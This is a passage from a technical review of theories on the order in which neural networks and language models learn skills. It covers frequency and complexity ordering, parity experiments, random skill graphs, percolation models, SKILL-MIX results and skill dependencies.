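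If κ_k is the same for all skills, the loss–complexity order is the same as the frequency order. Minniti and colleagues checked this on their 64 parity tasks, each of which is to compute the parity of two bits. More frequent tasks tended to be learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning, where −1 would be perfect agreement. So frequency explains most of the order when the tasks are nominally equally complex, but some tasks are still learned out of frequency order.

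The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects how much frequency matters. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network on two independent parity tasks, one used ten times as often as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn. To explain this, they built a simplified "geometry model" in which each skill is a direction in a space of 1,000 parameters, and trained it with three optimizers.

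- With plain gradient descent, the learning time of the rarer skill grew roughly as 1/p.
- With SignGD, which changes every parameter by the same amount and takes only the direction from the gradient, the rarer skill took at most about twice as long as the common one, however rare it was.
- With Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, the result was in between.

Under SignGD, the common skill has the larger gradient for almost every parameter, so it fixes the direction of almost every change. The rare skill makes little progress until the common one is finished, and then advances at full speed. Liu and colleagues summarise this competition in an equation for u_i, the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned:

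du_i/dt = −η · p_i·u_i / (Σ_j p_j·u_j + N_0)

Here η is an effective learning rate, and N_0 is the share of each update that helps no skill. As the network finishes learning the common skills, their terms vanish from the denominator and it learns the rare ones faster. The equation also implies that u_i^(1/p_i) is the same for all skills at any moment, so a more frequent skill is always ahead. The optimizer shortens the time between learning one skill and the next but preserves the frequency order, provided that the skills are equally difficult.

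The narrowing does matter when difficulty varies. Michaud and colleagues measured learning times proportional to p^(−0.81) instead of p^(−1) for multitask sparse parity, perhaps partly because they used Adam. If times follow that pattern, a skill ten times as difficult as another has to be 17 times as frequent, rather than ten times, to emerge at the same moment.

### The same skill has a different cost in each resource

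Parity tasks show how much these measures of complexity can differ. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that learn the parity of q bits in a d-bit input without being told which bits matter. A network with one hidden layer needs only q neurons to represent the answer. A learner with unlimited computing power needs about q·log d samples, enough to rule out the wrong sets of bits.

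Gradient descent needs far more computation, because only the complete set of bits helps predict the answer. When the data are noisy, any method that relies on estimated averages, as gradient descent does, needs a number of steps that grows as d raised to a power proportional to q. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of networks on parities of up to four bits, with inputs of up to 30 bits, and the networks came close to that limit.

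The table applies this to 100-bit inputs, using the number of possible sets of bits as a proxy for the computation that gradient descent needs.

| Task | Neurons needed | Information needed to identify the bits | Possible sets of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 2 bits | 2 | 12.3 bits | 4,950 |
| Parity of 3 bits | 3 | 17.3 bits | 161,700 |
| Parity of 4 bits | 4 | 21.9 bits | 3,921,225 |

Going from three bits to four raises the number of neurons by a third and the information by about a quarter, but it multiplies the number of sets by 24. Suppose a network must learn a four-bit parity used on 10% of samples and a three-bit parity used on 1%. If parameters are scarce, the network learns the four-bit task first, because it is ten times as useful and only a third larger. The order is the same if samples are scarce and computation is unlimited. If steps are scarce and learning time grows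 with the number of sets, the four-bit task takes about 2.4 times as long as the three-bit task, so the network learns it second.

The number of steps needed to learn a skill also depends on the batch size. Barak and colleagues analyse a single neuron whose incoming weights all start at 1. The gradients for the q relevant bits out of d differ from the others by an amount proportional to d^(−(q−1)/2), so about d^(q−1) samples are enough to detect the difference. For three bits out of 100, that is about 10,000 samples. With a very large batch, a network can find the right bits in one step, while with small batches it accumulates the same information over many steps. They also found that networks can learn from far fewer samples if training repeats them over many steps, with a penalty on large weights.

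These differences make it hard to test theories of learning order in general terms. If skills appear in order of frequency divided by "difficulty", that could support the free energy, knapsack or gradient account, depending on how the experimenters measured difficulty.

### When skills are not independent

The ranking by p_k·δ_k/Δλ_k treats the saving and the added complexity as fixed properties of a skill, but both can depend on what else the network has learned.

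In the NAND tasks of Minniti and colleagues, learning either of the two input bits first lowers the loss by 0.31 bits, and learning the other then lowers it by another 0.5. For one such task on its own, the posterior passes through a stage that uses a single bit only if the second bit adds more than 1.6 times as much complexity as the first. Otherwise it moves directly to using both.

Skills can also make each other redundant. Suppose a table of memorized sums lowers the mean loss by 0.01 nats and adds 5 units of complexity, while a rule for addition covers the same sums and more, lowering the loss by 0.015 nats for 15 units. On its own, the rule would become worthwhile at about 9,100 samples. But the posterior already favors the table from about 4,200 samples, and replacing it with the rule lowers the loss by only another 0.005 nats for 10 more units of complexity. The rule therefore doesn't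 replace the table until about 19,800 samples, and learning in this case removes a skill as well as adding one.

The complexities that two skills add can be summed exactly if the skills use separate parameters and their losses add. The weight of the combined region is then the product of the two skills' weights, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. This is why each parameter of a quadratic bowl adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient. The rule fails when parameters multiply each other, as the weights in successive layers do. In an example from Lau and colleagues, the loss w₁²·w₂⁴ has a learning coefficient of 1/4, whereas adding the individual coefficients of w₁² and w₂⁴, which are 1/2 and 1/4, would give 3/4.

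A component shared between skills can change the order in which they are learned. Suppose skills D and E both need a component that adds 10 units of complexity, plus 2 units each of their own, and that they lower the mean loss by 0.010 and 0.008 nats. If we rank them separately, each adds 12 units, so D's crossover is at about 11,200 samples and E's is at about 14,400. Together they add only 14 units, so the posterior shifts to solutions with both skills at about 6,900 samples. An unrelated skill with a crossover at 9,100 samples therefore comes after both, although the separate ranking puts it first.

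In the geometry model, skills can all use perpendicular directions only if the network has at least as many parameters as skills. With more skills than parameters, some directions must overlap, so progress on one skill changes others. Michaud and colleagues themselves suggest that it could make more sense to arrange skills in a hierarchy of dependencies than to treat them as independent.

### Common skills are often simple too

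The frequency order and the loss–complexity order are the same if rarer skills never add less complexity per nat saved on each use than more common ones. As frequency rank increases, p_k falls and Δλ_k/δ_k stays level or rises, so the ratio that sets the loss–complexity order, p_kδ_k/Δλ_k, also falls. If savings per use are also equal and complexity rises with rank, the simplicity order matches them too.

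Language has this property to some extent. The short word patterns that models learn first are also common. A two-word sequence such as "of the" occurs at least as often as any three-word sequence that contains it, such as "end of the", because every occurrence of the longer one includes the shorter. There are also far fewer distinct short sequences, so predicting from them is simpler.

Minniti and colleagues expect the same pattern in more abstract skills. Identifying a noun phrase is useful in many contexts and for many later computations, while debugging an off-by-one error in a loop combines many simpler computations and is rarely needed. If most complex skills are combinations of simpler ones, more complex skills will tend to be rarer.

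The two orders can differ only for pairs of skills in which the more common skill is also the more complex one. For example, "one of the" is a longer pattern than "maple syrup" but is far more common in most text. Following who did what in a long story is useful on a large share of tokens but takes more computation than recalling an obscure fact, which may be a simple lookup that a model almost never needs. A correlation between frequency and emergence time over all skills is therefore weak evidence for frequency order, because complexity could produce the same correlation if the common skills in the sample are the simple ones.

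The times at which skills are learned are slightly more informative than their order. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the free energy predicts that crossovers grow roughly as p^(−1.21) if Δλ/δ grows as k^0.3, and as p^(−1) if Δλ/δ is the same for every skill. But the difference between these exponents is about as large as the difference between −1 and the −0.81 that Michaud and colleagues measured on equally complex tasks, so an unexpected exponent could come from the optimizer as easily as from complexity.

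## What do random skill graphs predict about composite skills?

The quantization model assumes that each sample depends on at most one skill. Most real passages depend on several. To understand a short news story, for example, a reader has to work out what the pronouns refer to, follow causes and effects, and know something about the people involved. An ability that requires two or more skills at once is a composite skill. Random skill graphs model how composite skills become available by linking skills at random, either to texts or to each other, and applying results about random networks.

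### From prediction loss to failed questions

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) define a graph that links pieces of text to the skills needed to understand them. Each piece is between a paragraph and a few pages long and is linked to k skills chosen at random from the full list.

They measure understanding with multiple-choice questions added to the text when the model is tested. Their example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Any human reader asked who feared violence is certain of the answer. A model that gives equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of 0.69 nats on this question, all of it avoidable.

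Arora and Goyal assume that a model's mean loss on such questions stays close to its excess loss, which is how far its prediction loss is above the minimum possible. They prove only a weaker result. If the excess loss at a word is ε, there is a two-option question about that word that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε), which is 0.2 for ε = 0.02. But this question only asks which of two lists contains the next word, so it is a weak test of comprehension.

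Scaling up a model and its training data reduces excess loss by a much larger percentage than total loss. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.86 nats, of which 0.25 is excess. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data would halve the excess but lower the total by only 7%, to 1.73.

A model counts as failing a text if its total loss on that text's questions is at least 1/2. If the mean loss per text is δ, the share of failed texts, θ, is at most 2δ, since a larger share would push the mean above δ.

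### The theorem

A skill's failure rate is the share of the texts requiring it that the model fails. The theorem limits how many skills can have a high failure rate, given θ and k. It uses two more numbers, and neither α nor k has the meaning it had in the quantization model:

- α is the share of skills that we allow to be weak.
- β is how many times the average failure rate we allow the other skills to have.

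Whichever texts the model fails, at least a share 1 − α of the skills have a failure rate of at most βθ, provided that

H(θ) < k·θ·D, where D = αβ·log β + (1 − αβ)·log[(1 − αβ)/(1 − α)]

The logarithms are base 2, β > 1, αβ < 1, and H(θ) = −θ·log θ − (1 − θ)·log(1 − θ). This is the original condition with its terms rearranged. It holds for almost every random graph in which possible texts far outnumber skills.

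Suppose a model fails 10% of texts and each text requires eight skills. Then H(θ) = 0.469 and kθ = 0.8, so D must exceed 0.586. If we allow 20% of skills to be weak, the smallest β that satisfies this is 3.07, so at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of 31% or less.

The proof is a counting argument. With N texts, there are about 2^(N·H(θ)) ways to choose which ones the model fails. For any one choice, the failed texts have kθN links to skills in total. By chance, a group containing a share α of the skills should receive about a share α of those links. The probability that it receives a share αβ instead is about 2^(−kθN·D). When the condition holds, this probability is so small that probably none of the possible choices has its failures concentrated on so few skills.

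More skills per text give a stronger result, because each failure is spread over more skills. With 16 skills per text, the limit in the example falls from 31% to 24%. With two skills per text, no value of β satisfies the condition at α = 0.2. Arora and Goyal suggest that complex text should therefore teach skills more effectively than simple text, if the loss falls equally fast on both. That condition may well not hold, since complex text may be harder to predict.

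#### The errors can fall anywhere, but the links have to be random

Arora and Goyal's theorem allows a model's errors to fall on any set of texts, however closely related to the skills, because training has exposed the model to the same skill graph. If the errors fell randomly across texts, almost every skill would have a failure rate near θ, or 10% in the example, and the theorem would be trivial. The example's figure is 31% rather than 10% because the theorem also covers errors that are not random.

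The assumption that skills are linked to texts at random is doubtful. Suppose that the skills belong to ten subjects, such as law and chemistry, and that each text uses skills from only one subject. A model that fails 10% of texts could fail every chemistry text and no others, so a tenth of the skills would have a failure rate of 100%. With random links and eight skills per text, this could not happen, because the proof shows that the worst tenth of skills would have an average failure rate of at most 45%.

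In real text, some skills appear in many kinds of documents and others in only a few. A contract and a lab report both contain pronouns and causal claims, but only the lab report uses the vocabulary of chemistry. Arora and Goyal therefore divide the corpus into clusters, such as news, mathematics and code, and apply the theorem within each one. They acknowledge that the theory cannot predict how fast the loss falls in each cluster, so neither the theorem nor the mean loss would show whether mathematics improves later than news.

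### Pairs of skills and larger sets

The same theorem covers composite skills. For pairs, we join the texts two at a time and count a joined text as failed if the model fails either half, so the share of failures at most doubles, to 2θ. Each joined text uses 2k random skills, which we can treat as k random pairs. If we count each pair as a single skill, the theorem applies with 2θ in place of θ. For sets of t skills, it applies with tθ.

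The table gives the resulting limits for k = 8 and α = 0.2. Each entry is the highest failure rate that the theorem allows among the best 80% of skills, pairs or sets of four. Each row corresponds to about ten times the parameters and data of the row above.

| Share of texts failed, θ | Single skills | Pairs | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 98% | No limit |
| 0.1 | 31% | 56% | 98% |
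| 0.05 | 16% | 31% | 56% |
| 0.025 | 9% | 16% | 31% |

A model has the same limit on pairs as the model one row up has on single skills. Arora and Goyal conclude that composite skills emerge at "very similar scaling" to their parts. That is a fair description given the number of pairs, since ten thousand skills form about 50 million pairs and mastering most of them takes only ten times as much data. It is less fair for computation, because ten times the parameters and ten times the data take about 100 times the computation, which means a long wait in practice. These limits are for the worst case, so real models could acquire pairs sooner.

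Much of this result follows from the definition of competence. Every text requires k skills, and if a model fails a text, the failure counts against all k. In the example, a model therefore counts as good at resolving pronouns only if it can resolve them in texts that also require seven other random skills, which means it is already combining skills. Arora and Goyal chose this strict definition so that they would not have to define what combining skills means. As a result, the theory cannot describe a model that has learned two skills separately but cannot yet use them together.

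#### Which skills come first?

The theorem bounds how many skills can be weak but does not identify them. It also assumes the scaling law, so it does not explain why the loss falls or what the network learns in the process. Unlike Michaud and colleagues, Arora and Goyal treat competence as a success rate that rises gradually.

The theory leans towards frequency order. When texts use some skills more often than others, Arora and Goyal replace each skill with a number of identical copies proportional to its frequency. "At least 80% of skills" then means at least 80% of all skill use. If frequencies follow the quantization model's power law with an exponent of 1.4, the 32 most used skills make up about 80% of use, and the theorem would allow a model to be weak at every other skill.

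Simple counting limits how often a model can fail texts that require a given skill. A model that fails 10% of all texts can fail at most a quarter of the texts that require a skill used in 40% of them, but it could fail every text that requires a skill used in 5%. Only common skills are therefore sure to be learned early. This doesn't predict that skills are learned in order of frequency, because rare skills might be learned early too. Complexity enters the theory only through whatever influence it has on the scaling law.

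### Giant components

A second kind of random graph links skills to each other. Unlike Arora and Goyal, Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, distinguish having a skill from being able to combine it with others.

In Nayak and Varshney's model, a network first learns concepts, which correspond to the quantization model's skills. The number of concepts it can hold is proportional to its number of parameters. The network learns a concept from a text when it already knows every other concept in that text. Learning one concept may leave other texts with only one unknown concept, so the network can then learn from those too. The process stops when every remaining text contains at least two unknown concepts. The same mathematics describes how some error-correcting codes recover lost symbols. Nayak and Varshney use this mathematics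 to derive the Chinchilla rule that model size and data should grow in proportion, which Arora and Goyal assume.

Skills depend on concepts and come in levels from basic to advanced. An advanced skill also depends on some skills from the level below. At each level, two skills are linked if they appear together in the training text through enough different pairs of concepts, and more advanced levels require more pairs.

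The main assumption is that the ability to combine skills is transitive. If a model was trained on examples that combine metaphor with irony and examples that combine irony with syllogism, it can combine metaphor with syllogism, even if no training example does. A model can therefore perform a task if chains of such pairs connect all the skills the task requires.

The links at each level form an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every pair of nodes is linked with the same probability, independently of the others. Let c be the mean number of links per skill. If c is below 1, the graph consists of many small groups. Above 1, one group, called the giant component, contains a substantial share γ of all the skills. A skill is outside the giant component if none of its links leads into it. Since it has cγ such links on average, the probability of having none is e^(−cγ), and so

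γ = 1 − e^(−cγ)

A task that requires m skills at this level succeeds with probability at least γ^m, the probability that all m skills are in the giant component.

| Mean links per skill, c | Share in the giant component, γ | Any two skills, γ² | Five skills, γ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 3% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 34% | 7% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 63% | 32% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 88% | 74% |

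Raising the average number of links per skill, c, from 1.1 to 2 multiplies the share of skills in the giant component by 4.5 and the success rate on the five-skill task by about 1,900. With 1,000 skills, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and only 1,000 of them are linked at c = 2. Training text that demonstrates this 0.2% of pairs would let a model combine the skills in 63% of all pairs.

The rise is abrupt for two reasons. The first is that the giant component appears suddenly, at c = 1. The second is that success on the five-skill task depends on five growing probabilities multiplied together, which keeps the task almost impossible at c = 1.1 and produces most of the rise later. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that sudden improvements in language models can result from scoring methods that give no credit for partial success. Nayak and Varshney accept that the choice of measure matters,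 but argue that a real threshold in the ability to combine skills underlies these improvements. Their model contains both effects, so a sharp rise on a many-skill benchmark would not be enough to determine which one was responsible.

When a task draws on skills from several levels, its accuracy is an average of curves that rise at different model sizes. Accuracy rises smoothly if the skills are spread evenly around one level, but it rises, levels off and rises again if they are concentrated at a few widely separated levels. A plateau could come before another jump, but nobody could tell from the plateau alone whether one was coming.

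Within a level, the model treats all skills alike, so it predicts no order among them. Nayak and Varshney state that concepts have no inherent order in their framework. If some skills were used more than others, the common ones would usually become combinable first, so frequency order would hold as a tendency. For example, if most skills have 1.5 links on average, but a common skill has 4.5 and a rare one has 0.5, the probability of being in the giant component is 93% for the common skill and 25% for the rare one. Across levels, the order runs from basic to advanced, which resembles simplicity order, but this comes from the requirements that the researchers built in.

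### Percolation in trained networks

The sudden appearance of a large connected group is called percolation, after the study of how liquids flow through porous material. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on transformers trained on an artificial language. The language has a grammar and rules about which words go together. For example, a man can walk but a telephone cannot. In the basic setup, 900 entities and 18,000 properties are divided equally among ten classes. An entity can have any property in its class, but the training text includes only 15% of the allowed pairs.

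The network has to infer the pairs it has not seen. If it has seen that men walk, that lawyers walk and that men can be stoic, a chain links "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic", so it could infer that lawyers can be stoic. The theory predicts that such inferences become possible on a large scale once the chains connect.

If each of the |E| entities is linked to each of the |K| properties with probability p, an entity has about p|K| properties and each property has about p|E| entities. Going out and back along the links then multiplies the number of entities reached by about p²|E||K|. The chains keep growing if this number is above 1, so the threshold is p = 1/√(|E||K|), or about √(|E||K|) links in total. Training adds links at a steady rate, so the transition should occur after a number of steps proportional to √|K| when |E| is fixed.

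The networks learned in three phases. They produced grammatical sentences after about 100 steps, suddenly began to match subjects, verbs and objects correctly at about 1,000 steps, and started to improve quickly at matching entities with descriptive properties only after about 10,000 steps. Their accuracy on this last task reached 30% to 35%. Memorizing the pairs in the training text would have given about 15%, and at most 20%, so the networks were inferring pairs they had not seen.

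As predicted, the start time of this third phase was proportional to √|K|, where |K| is the number of descriptive properties. With four times as many properties, the phase started about twice as late. This is evidence against the simplest version of frequency order, in which a network learns each property separately after a fixed number of examples. Each property would appear a quarter as often, so such a network would take four times as long. Sharing information between properties made the delay smaller.

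The prediction failed for a composite task, unscrambling sentences, which requires both the grammar and the matching rules. For sentences with descriptive properties, the start of learning scaled as |K|^1.5, so quadrupling the number of properties delayed it by a factor of eight. Doubling the number of entities raised this exponent to nearly 2, while the exponent for matching stayed at 0.5. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation, but suspect that learning to unscramble interacts with learning other mechanisms. Percolation therefore predicted how changes to the language would shift the point at which the underlying knowledge spreads, but not the point at which the network uses that knowledge in a composite task. The theory does not predict the actual training step at which the transition happens.

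*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, gives a more general version in which a capability appears when the learned regularities relevant to a task form a connected component. The network of Lubana and colleagues is a special case. Nobody has yet drawn such a graph for a language model trained on ordinary text, where the nodes are unknown.

#### Percolation as a source of frequency order

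Percolation can also describe the data rather than the learner. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) places all possible inputs on a grid and links two neighbouring inputs if the same function gives the right answer for both. Each connected cluster of inputs acts as one skill, and the cluster's size determines how often the skill is used.

If the links are random and their density is exactly at the percolation threshold, cluster sizes follow a power law. In a grid with six or more dimensions, the cluster at rank k has size proportional to 1/k², so the tenth largest cluster is a hundredth the size of the largest. A network with limited capacity does best by modelling the largest cluster first, then extending to the next as the first becomes well modelled. This strategy learns clusters in order of frequency, and the percolation model gives a reason for the power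 law that Michaud and colleagues assume.

Above the threshold, a single cluster dominates the data, and the network approximates one function more and more closely instead of learning separate skills in order. The theory's exponent is hard to reconcile with language models. Cluster sizes proportional to 1/k² correspond to α = 1 in the quantization model, but estimates from language models lie between 0.08 and 0.34. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Brill measures capacity in effective degrees of freedom and leaves open how to convert these to parameters. Brill's tests used simple regression models on simulated clusters.

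### Does combining known skills add complexity?

The theories of learning order give different answers for composite skills, and the difference depends on what combining costs.

Random-graph theories predict that models learn composite skills with much shorter delays than frequency order implies, because a model doesn't have to see most combinations. If every combination were a separate skill and models learned skills in order of frequency, they would learn composite skills long after their parts. Two unrelated skills that each appear in 1% of texts appear together in 0.01%, so the pair would need 100 times as many samples as either skill alone. A combination of five such skills would appear in one text in ten billion.

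The loss–complexity order of composite skills could agree with either theory, depending on how much complexity combining skills adds. In an invented example, a model has 100 skills, and being able to combine any two of them lowers the mean loss by 0.01 nats in total, spread evenly over the 4,950 pairs. If one general mechanism handles every combination and adds 50 units of complexity, its crossover is at about 54,500 samples, and the model gains all the pairs together. If each pair adds its own unit of complexity, each pair's crossover is at about 7.9 million samples. If combining adds no complexity, the model can combine two skills as soon as it has learned both. Arora and Goyal's theory is closest to the last case and Nayak and Varshney's to the first, although neither measures complexity.

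#### SKILL-MIX

The SKILL-MIX test, introduced in *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur, Goyal, Arora and colleagues, 2023), checks whether language models can combine skills in ways they have not seen. It uses 101 language skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (inferring Q from "if P then Q" and "P"), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. Each question picks k skills and one topic at random and asks the model for a few sentences on the topic that illustrate all k skills. The question includes a definition and an example of each skill, so the difficulty lies mainly in combining them. Another language model grades the answers, and humans spot-check the grades.

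There are about 79 million sets of five skills, which make 7.9 billion questions when combined with the topics, so most questions have no close match in any training text. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills.

Most of the models that Yu and colleagues tested in 2023 already had trouble combining three skills. GPT-4, then the strongest, did reasonably well with five. They estimate that at least a third of its correct answers with five skills, and most of those with six, combined skills and topics in a way that had not occurred in its training text. If that is right, the model cannot have learned these combinations as separate skills from a fixed number of examples, because there were no examples. The estimate depends on assumptions about how often each skill appears in GPT-4's training corpus, which OpenAI has not published.

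Skill frequency still mattered, since removing 17 skills that were especially common in web text made the test much harder for most models. This fits Arora and Goyal's expectation that combinations of frequent skills emerge sooner. But the test does not fully separate knowing a skill from combining it with others, so the models may simply have understood the rarer skills less well.

Training can improve a model's ability to combine skills. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, fine-tuned smaller models on texts that combined several skills, and the models improved even at combining skills that had not appeared in that training. A separate mechanism for each pair of skills could not produce this improvement, so it points to a shared ability that a model can learn once and use for many combinations. It also suggests that these models had not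 fully acquired that ability when they learned the individual skills.

The most recent results, from small models, conflict. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) chose two of the 10 publicly released SKILL-MIX skills that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model handled badly, modus ponens and statistical syllogism. It taught the model a new token for each skill in separate training runs. On 50 questions that required both skills, the model reached high accuracy using the two tokens together, although it had never trained on the pair.

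*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 30 ordered pairs of text-editing skills. When a single request called for two edits, larger models applied the earlier one more often (59%, 60% and 72% of outputs) but the later one less often (22%, 12% and 10%). Putting the word "then" between the two edits raised the rate for the later one by at most three percentage points. Most of the skills worked almost perfectly when the model received a correct result from the first step, so the models failed at combining the skills.

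Both of these studies added skills to finished models, so they do not show how combinations develop during pretraining. The first covered only one pair of skills, in a format where a single passage can show both at once, and the second covered 30 pairs of edits. SKILL-MIX scores for the frontier models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and those models may combine skills far more reliably than GPT-4 did in 2023. But in small models at least, having two skills does not guarantee that a model can use them together. Nayak and Varshney's graph allows for this case, while Arora and Goyal's definition of competence leaves it out.

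## What happens to the order when one skill needs another?

Long multiplication uses one-digit products, so a network that can't multiply 7 by 8 can't use the method to work out 347 × 58. The quantization model treats skills as independent, a simplification that Michaud and colleagues question, so it can rank a skill ahead of the skills it depends on.

Minniti and colleagues replace the ranked list with a partial order. Skill r is a prerequisite of skill q if the network, given its current state and its training data, cannot learn q before r. Among the skills whose prerequisites it already has, the network next learns the one with the highest ratio of use frequency to conditional complexity. Each new skill can make others available and make them easier to learn, so the ranking has to be recalculated after every step. In Nayak and Varshney's random graph, the network also cannot learn advanced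 skills before their prerequisites.

### A worked example with two skills

The figures in this example are invented. In some training text, one-digit products appear on their own in 0.2% of samples, and long multiplications appear in 5%. Each skill saves 1 nat per use. One-digit products add 10 units of complexity, and long multiplication adds another 5 once the network has learned one-digit products. Suppose that the conditional complexities for gradient descent are also 10 and 5, so learning takes 10/p or 5/p units of time.

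| Account | One-digit products learned at | Long multiplication learned at |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy, if the skills were independent | 54,500 samples | 650 samples |
| Free energy, with the dependency | 2,200 samples | 2,200 samples |
| Gradient descent, if the skills were independent | 5,000 time units | 100 time units |
| Gradient descent, if long multiplications also teach one-digit products | 190 time units | 290 time units |
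| Gradient descent, if they don't | 5,000 time units | 5,100 time units |

Free energy is calculated for whole solutions. A network that can do long multiplication already contains the one-digit products, so the comparison is between a network with neither skill and one with both, which saves 0.052 nats for 15 units of complexity. The posterior therefore shifts to both skills together. The prerequisite arrives about 25 times earlier, and the common skill 3.4 times later, than each would on its own. Every further skill that uses the prerequisite makes it worth learning sooner, as in the earlier example of two skills that share a component.

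Under gradient descent, the result depends on whether training on long multiplications teaches the network one-digit products before it can do the rest of the procedure. If it does, the network learns the products from 5.2% of samples. If not, the network learns them only from the rare samples that show a product on its own, and a skill that appears in 5% of the text takes 51 times as long to learn as its frequency suggests. Real long multiplication is probably somewhere in between, because the last digit of the answer depends on a single one-digit product.

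Frequency order can accommodate prerequisites if a skill counts as used on every sample that requires it, whether directly or through another skill. A prerequisite is then never rarer than the skills that depend on it. Minniti and colleagues count frequency this way. But in the last row of the table, most of the samples in that count do not help the network.

### A skill that networks learned only from its parts

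Parity is an extreme case of the last row, because knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the parity of all of them. In multitask sparse parity, exactly one control bit is on in each sample. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, allowed several to be on at once, in which case the answer is the parity of all the bits that belong to those subtasks. They used four subtasks with four bits each, out of 64 task bits, so the composite task with all four control bits on is a 16-bit parity.

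They trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons in two ways. Some were trained only on the composite task, with 2,000 samples per batch. Others were trained on 10,000 samples per batch, divided equally between the composite task and the four simple subtasks. Of the 40 networks trained on the mixture, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, typically within 200 million. None of the 40 trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion.

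One fifth of the samples in the mixture were composite, so a typical successful network had seen at most 40 million of them. The failed networks had seen 50 times as many. If learning time were proportional to 1/p, where p is a task's frequency, raising the composite task's frequency from 20% to 100% would have made learning five times as fast.

The failure occurs because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the four simple parities can get the composite answer by taking the parity of four values it already computes. A Bayesian learner that considered every set of 16 bits would almost certainly find the right one from 60 samples, so we can't tell from the free energy that the composite task needs its parts.

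Depth helped with the mixture. Networks with one hidden layer learned the composite task in 19 of 40 runs, and much more slowly, but they still did better than networks trained on the composite task alone. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the simple subtasks help in some way besides letting a later layer combine an earlier layer's results.

They call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. Many specialised systems learn well from narrow data. A self-driving car, for example, does not need to train on a broad range of text.

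#### When the dependent skill comes first

A network can sometimes learn a skill without first learning its usual prerequisite. In the multiplication example, suppose that a less general method for long multiplication has a conditional complexity of 200. Learning it takes 4,000 units of time, less than the 5,100 needed to learn long multiplication through one-digit products, so the network learns long multiplication first. If one-digit products appeared in 0.4% of samples instead of 0.2%, the usual route would take 2,600 units, and the network would learn one-digit products first.

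Minniti and colleagues produced this kind of reversal in trained networks. Each "parent" task was a two-bit parity, and the answer to each "child" task was the NAND of its parent's answer and another two-bit parity. They varied only how often parent and child tasks appeared in the training data, and ran each setting from three random starting points.

| Frequency of a child relative to its parent | Child learned before its parent |
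|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 pairs |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 pairs |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 pairs |

Each child's answer depends on at most four bits, so learning it directly is feasible, unlike learning a 16-bit parity. In a larger hierarchy of 60 tasks, learning time was proportional to p^(−0.98), and each additional level of depth increased it by about 14%. Minniti and colleagues interpret this as depth slowing learning mildly. The slowdown doesn't show that deeper tasks strictly require shallower ones or that the network reuses their results.

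These results mean that a task's definition alone can't establish that one skill is a prerequisite for another. The same two skills can be learned in either order, depending on the mix of training data and how hard it is to learn one directly, without the other.

### Measuring dependencies between skills

The dependencies between skills in ordinary text aren't known in advance, so *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) measures them by training models. It defines a skill as a behaviour that a model gets better at when it trains on the associated data. Its graph has an edge from skill i to skill j if the model needs no more data to learn j from an equal mixture of both skills than from j alone. An edge therefore means that examples of i in this mixture are at least as useful for learning j as the examples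 of j they replace.

The direct way to find the edges is to train for a fixed number of steps on each skill and on each pair, and draw an edge wherever the pair gives a lower loss than the skill alone. With 23 skills, this takes 276 runs. An approximation is to train briefly on each skill alone and check which other skills' losses fall, which takes only 23 runs.

Whether such a graph gives an order depends on how the researcher divides the data. When Chen and colleagues divided Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, by type of instruction, the graph had 97.4% of the possible edges. Nearly every skill helped every other, so there was no order to exploit, and sampling the types equally lowered the loss by only 0.007 on average compared with random sampling. When they divided a collection of legal texts by source, the graph had only 3.9% of the possible edges, so the sources barely helped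 one another. The graph of task categories in Natural Instructions, a large set of language tasks, had 42.7%.

In some cases, experiments have shown clear dependencies between skills. In the LEGO dataset's puzzles, each letter is either 0 or 1 and is defined as equal or opposite to another letter. Skill i is working out the ith letter in the chain. A model trained on an equal mixture of the first three skills learned the third in 35.9% fewer steps than a model trained on the third alone. On Natural Instructions, a model trained on a mixture of question writing and question answering in English and Spanish had a 4.1% lower loss on Spanish question writing than a model trained only on that skill, although it saw a quarter as many examples of it.

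An edge in a skill graph can mean that training on one skill speeds up learning another, even if the second doesn't require the first. In three-digit addition, the ones digit of the answer doesn't depend on the tens digits, but a model trained on both learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps than one trained on the ones digit alone. Edges can also run in both directions between two skills, which would be impossible if every edge marked a strict prerequisite.

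#### Using the graph to order the training data

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SKILL-IT, chooses how much of each skill to include in the next round of training. The share of skill i is proportional to

exp(η · Σ_j A_ij · L_j)

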